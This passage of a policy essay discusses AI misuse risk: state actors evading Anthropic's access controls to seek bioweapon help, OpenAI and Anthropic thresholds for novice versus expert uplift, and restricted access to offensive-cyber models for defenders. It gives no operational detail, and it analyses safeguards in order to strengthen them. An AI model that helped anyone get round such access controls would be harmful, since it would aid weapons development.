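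It fails against skilled people whose institutions support the misuse. Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that it had disrupted five cases in which people might have been using its models to support biological weapons development. In two of them, according to Bettelheim and Owens, researchers wanted help with gain-of-function work, which enhances dangerous viruses to study them. Anthropic didn't conclude that an attack was imminent, but it linked the cases to state actors who "routinely evade our access controls" and argued for checking both users' accounts and their institutions. However, an institution's assurances are unreliable if the government behind it wants the weapon.

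### Separate thresholds for novices and experts

The main thresholds for biological and chemical weapons separate helping novices cause known harms from helping experts create new ones. OpenAI's "High" level covers the first kind. In the 2025 text of its Preparedness Framework, the next level, "Critical", covers models that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that could complete the work without human intervention when connected to laboratory equipment.

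Anthropic makes a similar division in its safety policy and system cards, its published reports on each model's tests. CB-1 concerns giving people with basic technical backgrounds help with known weapons, and CB-2 concerns new weapons that could cause far more damage.

If AI adds knowledge or levels expertise, it should cross the novice threshold first. If it multiplies expertise, it could reach the expert threshold while beginners still fail. A company that tested only beginners would then miss the danger, so the two thresholds need different trials. An agent more skilled than the best human expert would cross both at once.

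An expert who uses AI to make a *known* weapon much faster doesn't clearly fall under either kind of threshold, because she isn't a novice and the threat isn't new. Yet the multiplier model predicts this kind of help, and agents that supervise routine work could also provide it. Both companies can still consider it when they assess a model, but a threshold that names only novices doesn't require them to act on it.

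### Giving defenders a head start

Developers who restrict access are betting that skilled defenders will gain most from the strongest models, at least for a while. Anthropic presented Glasswing as an urgent attempt to use Mythos Preview for defence before such capabilities spread to people who wouldn't use them safely. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organisations would join if they met its security requirements. Mosk notes that OpenAI and Anthropic also limit risky hacking requests in their public models and offer less restricted versions only to vetted security professionals.

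Restricted access makes most sense if AI multiplies expertise. If AI levels expertise, the clinic would gain more from the model than Microsoft would, so restricted access gives the model to the wrong defenders. But the clinic benefits when Microsoft repairs the software the clinic runs, so restricted access can help weak organisations that never use the model. It helps less with software that a company has written for itself, and it doesn't help customers who don't install the repairs. It also leaves out companies in countries the developer won't serve, even though people elsewhere use those companies' products.

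The main objection is that attackers won't have to wait long. Schneier claims that smaller, open models are already as good as the best closed ones, especially when several work together. But Mosk cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that two leading Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, perform on hacking tasks like American models released four to seven months earlier. Both companies release open-weight models. Stephen Casper estimates a similar gap of about six months.

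At that rate, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would appear between August and November 2026. It could take longer, because Mythos was an unusually large advance and an average lag is a poor guide to how long competitors need to match an exceptional model. On a US government test of writing working attacks, Mythos scored 57.2, compared with 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 21.4 for GLM-5.2, which came out two months after Glasswing began.

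Whether a few months is enough depends mostly on how quickly defenders prepare and install fixes. Suppose a company finds a flaw on the day it gets access and takes the customary 90 days to prepare a fix, and its customer takes the median 43 days to install it. That is 133 days, or more than four months, so the customer could still be exposed when an open-weight model that can find the same flaw becomes available. If the company shipped the fix in two weeks and the customer installed it within another week, they would have more than three months to spare.
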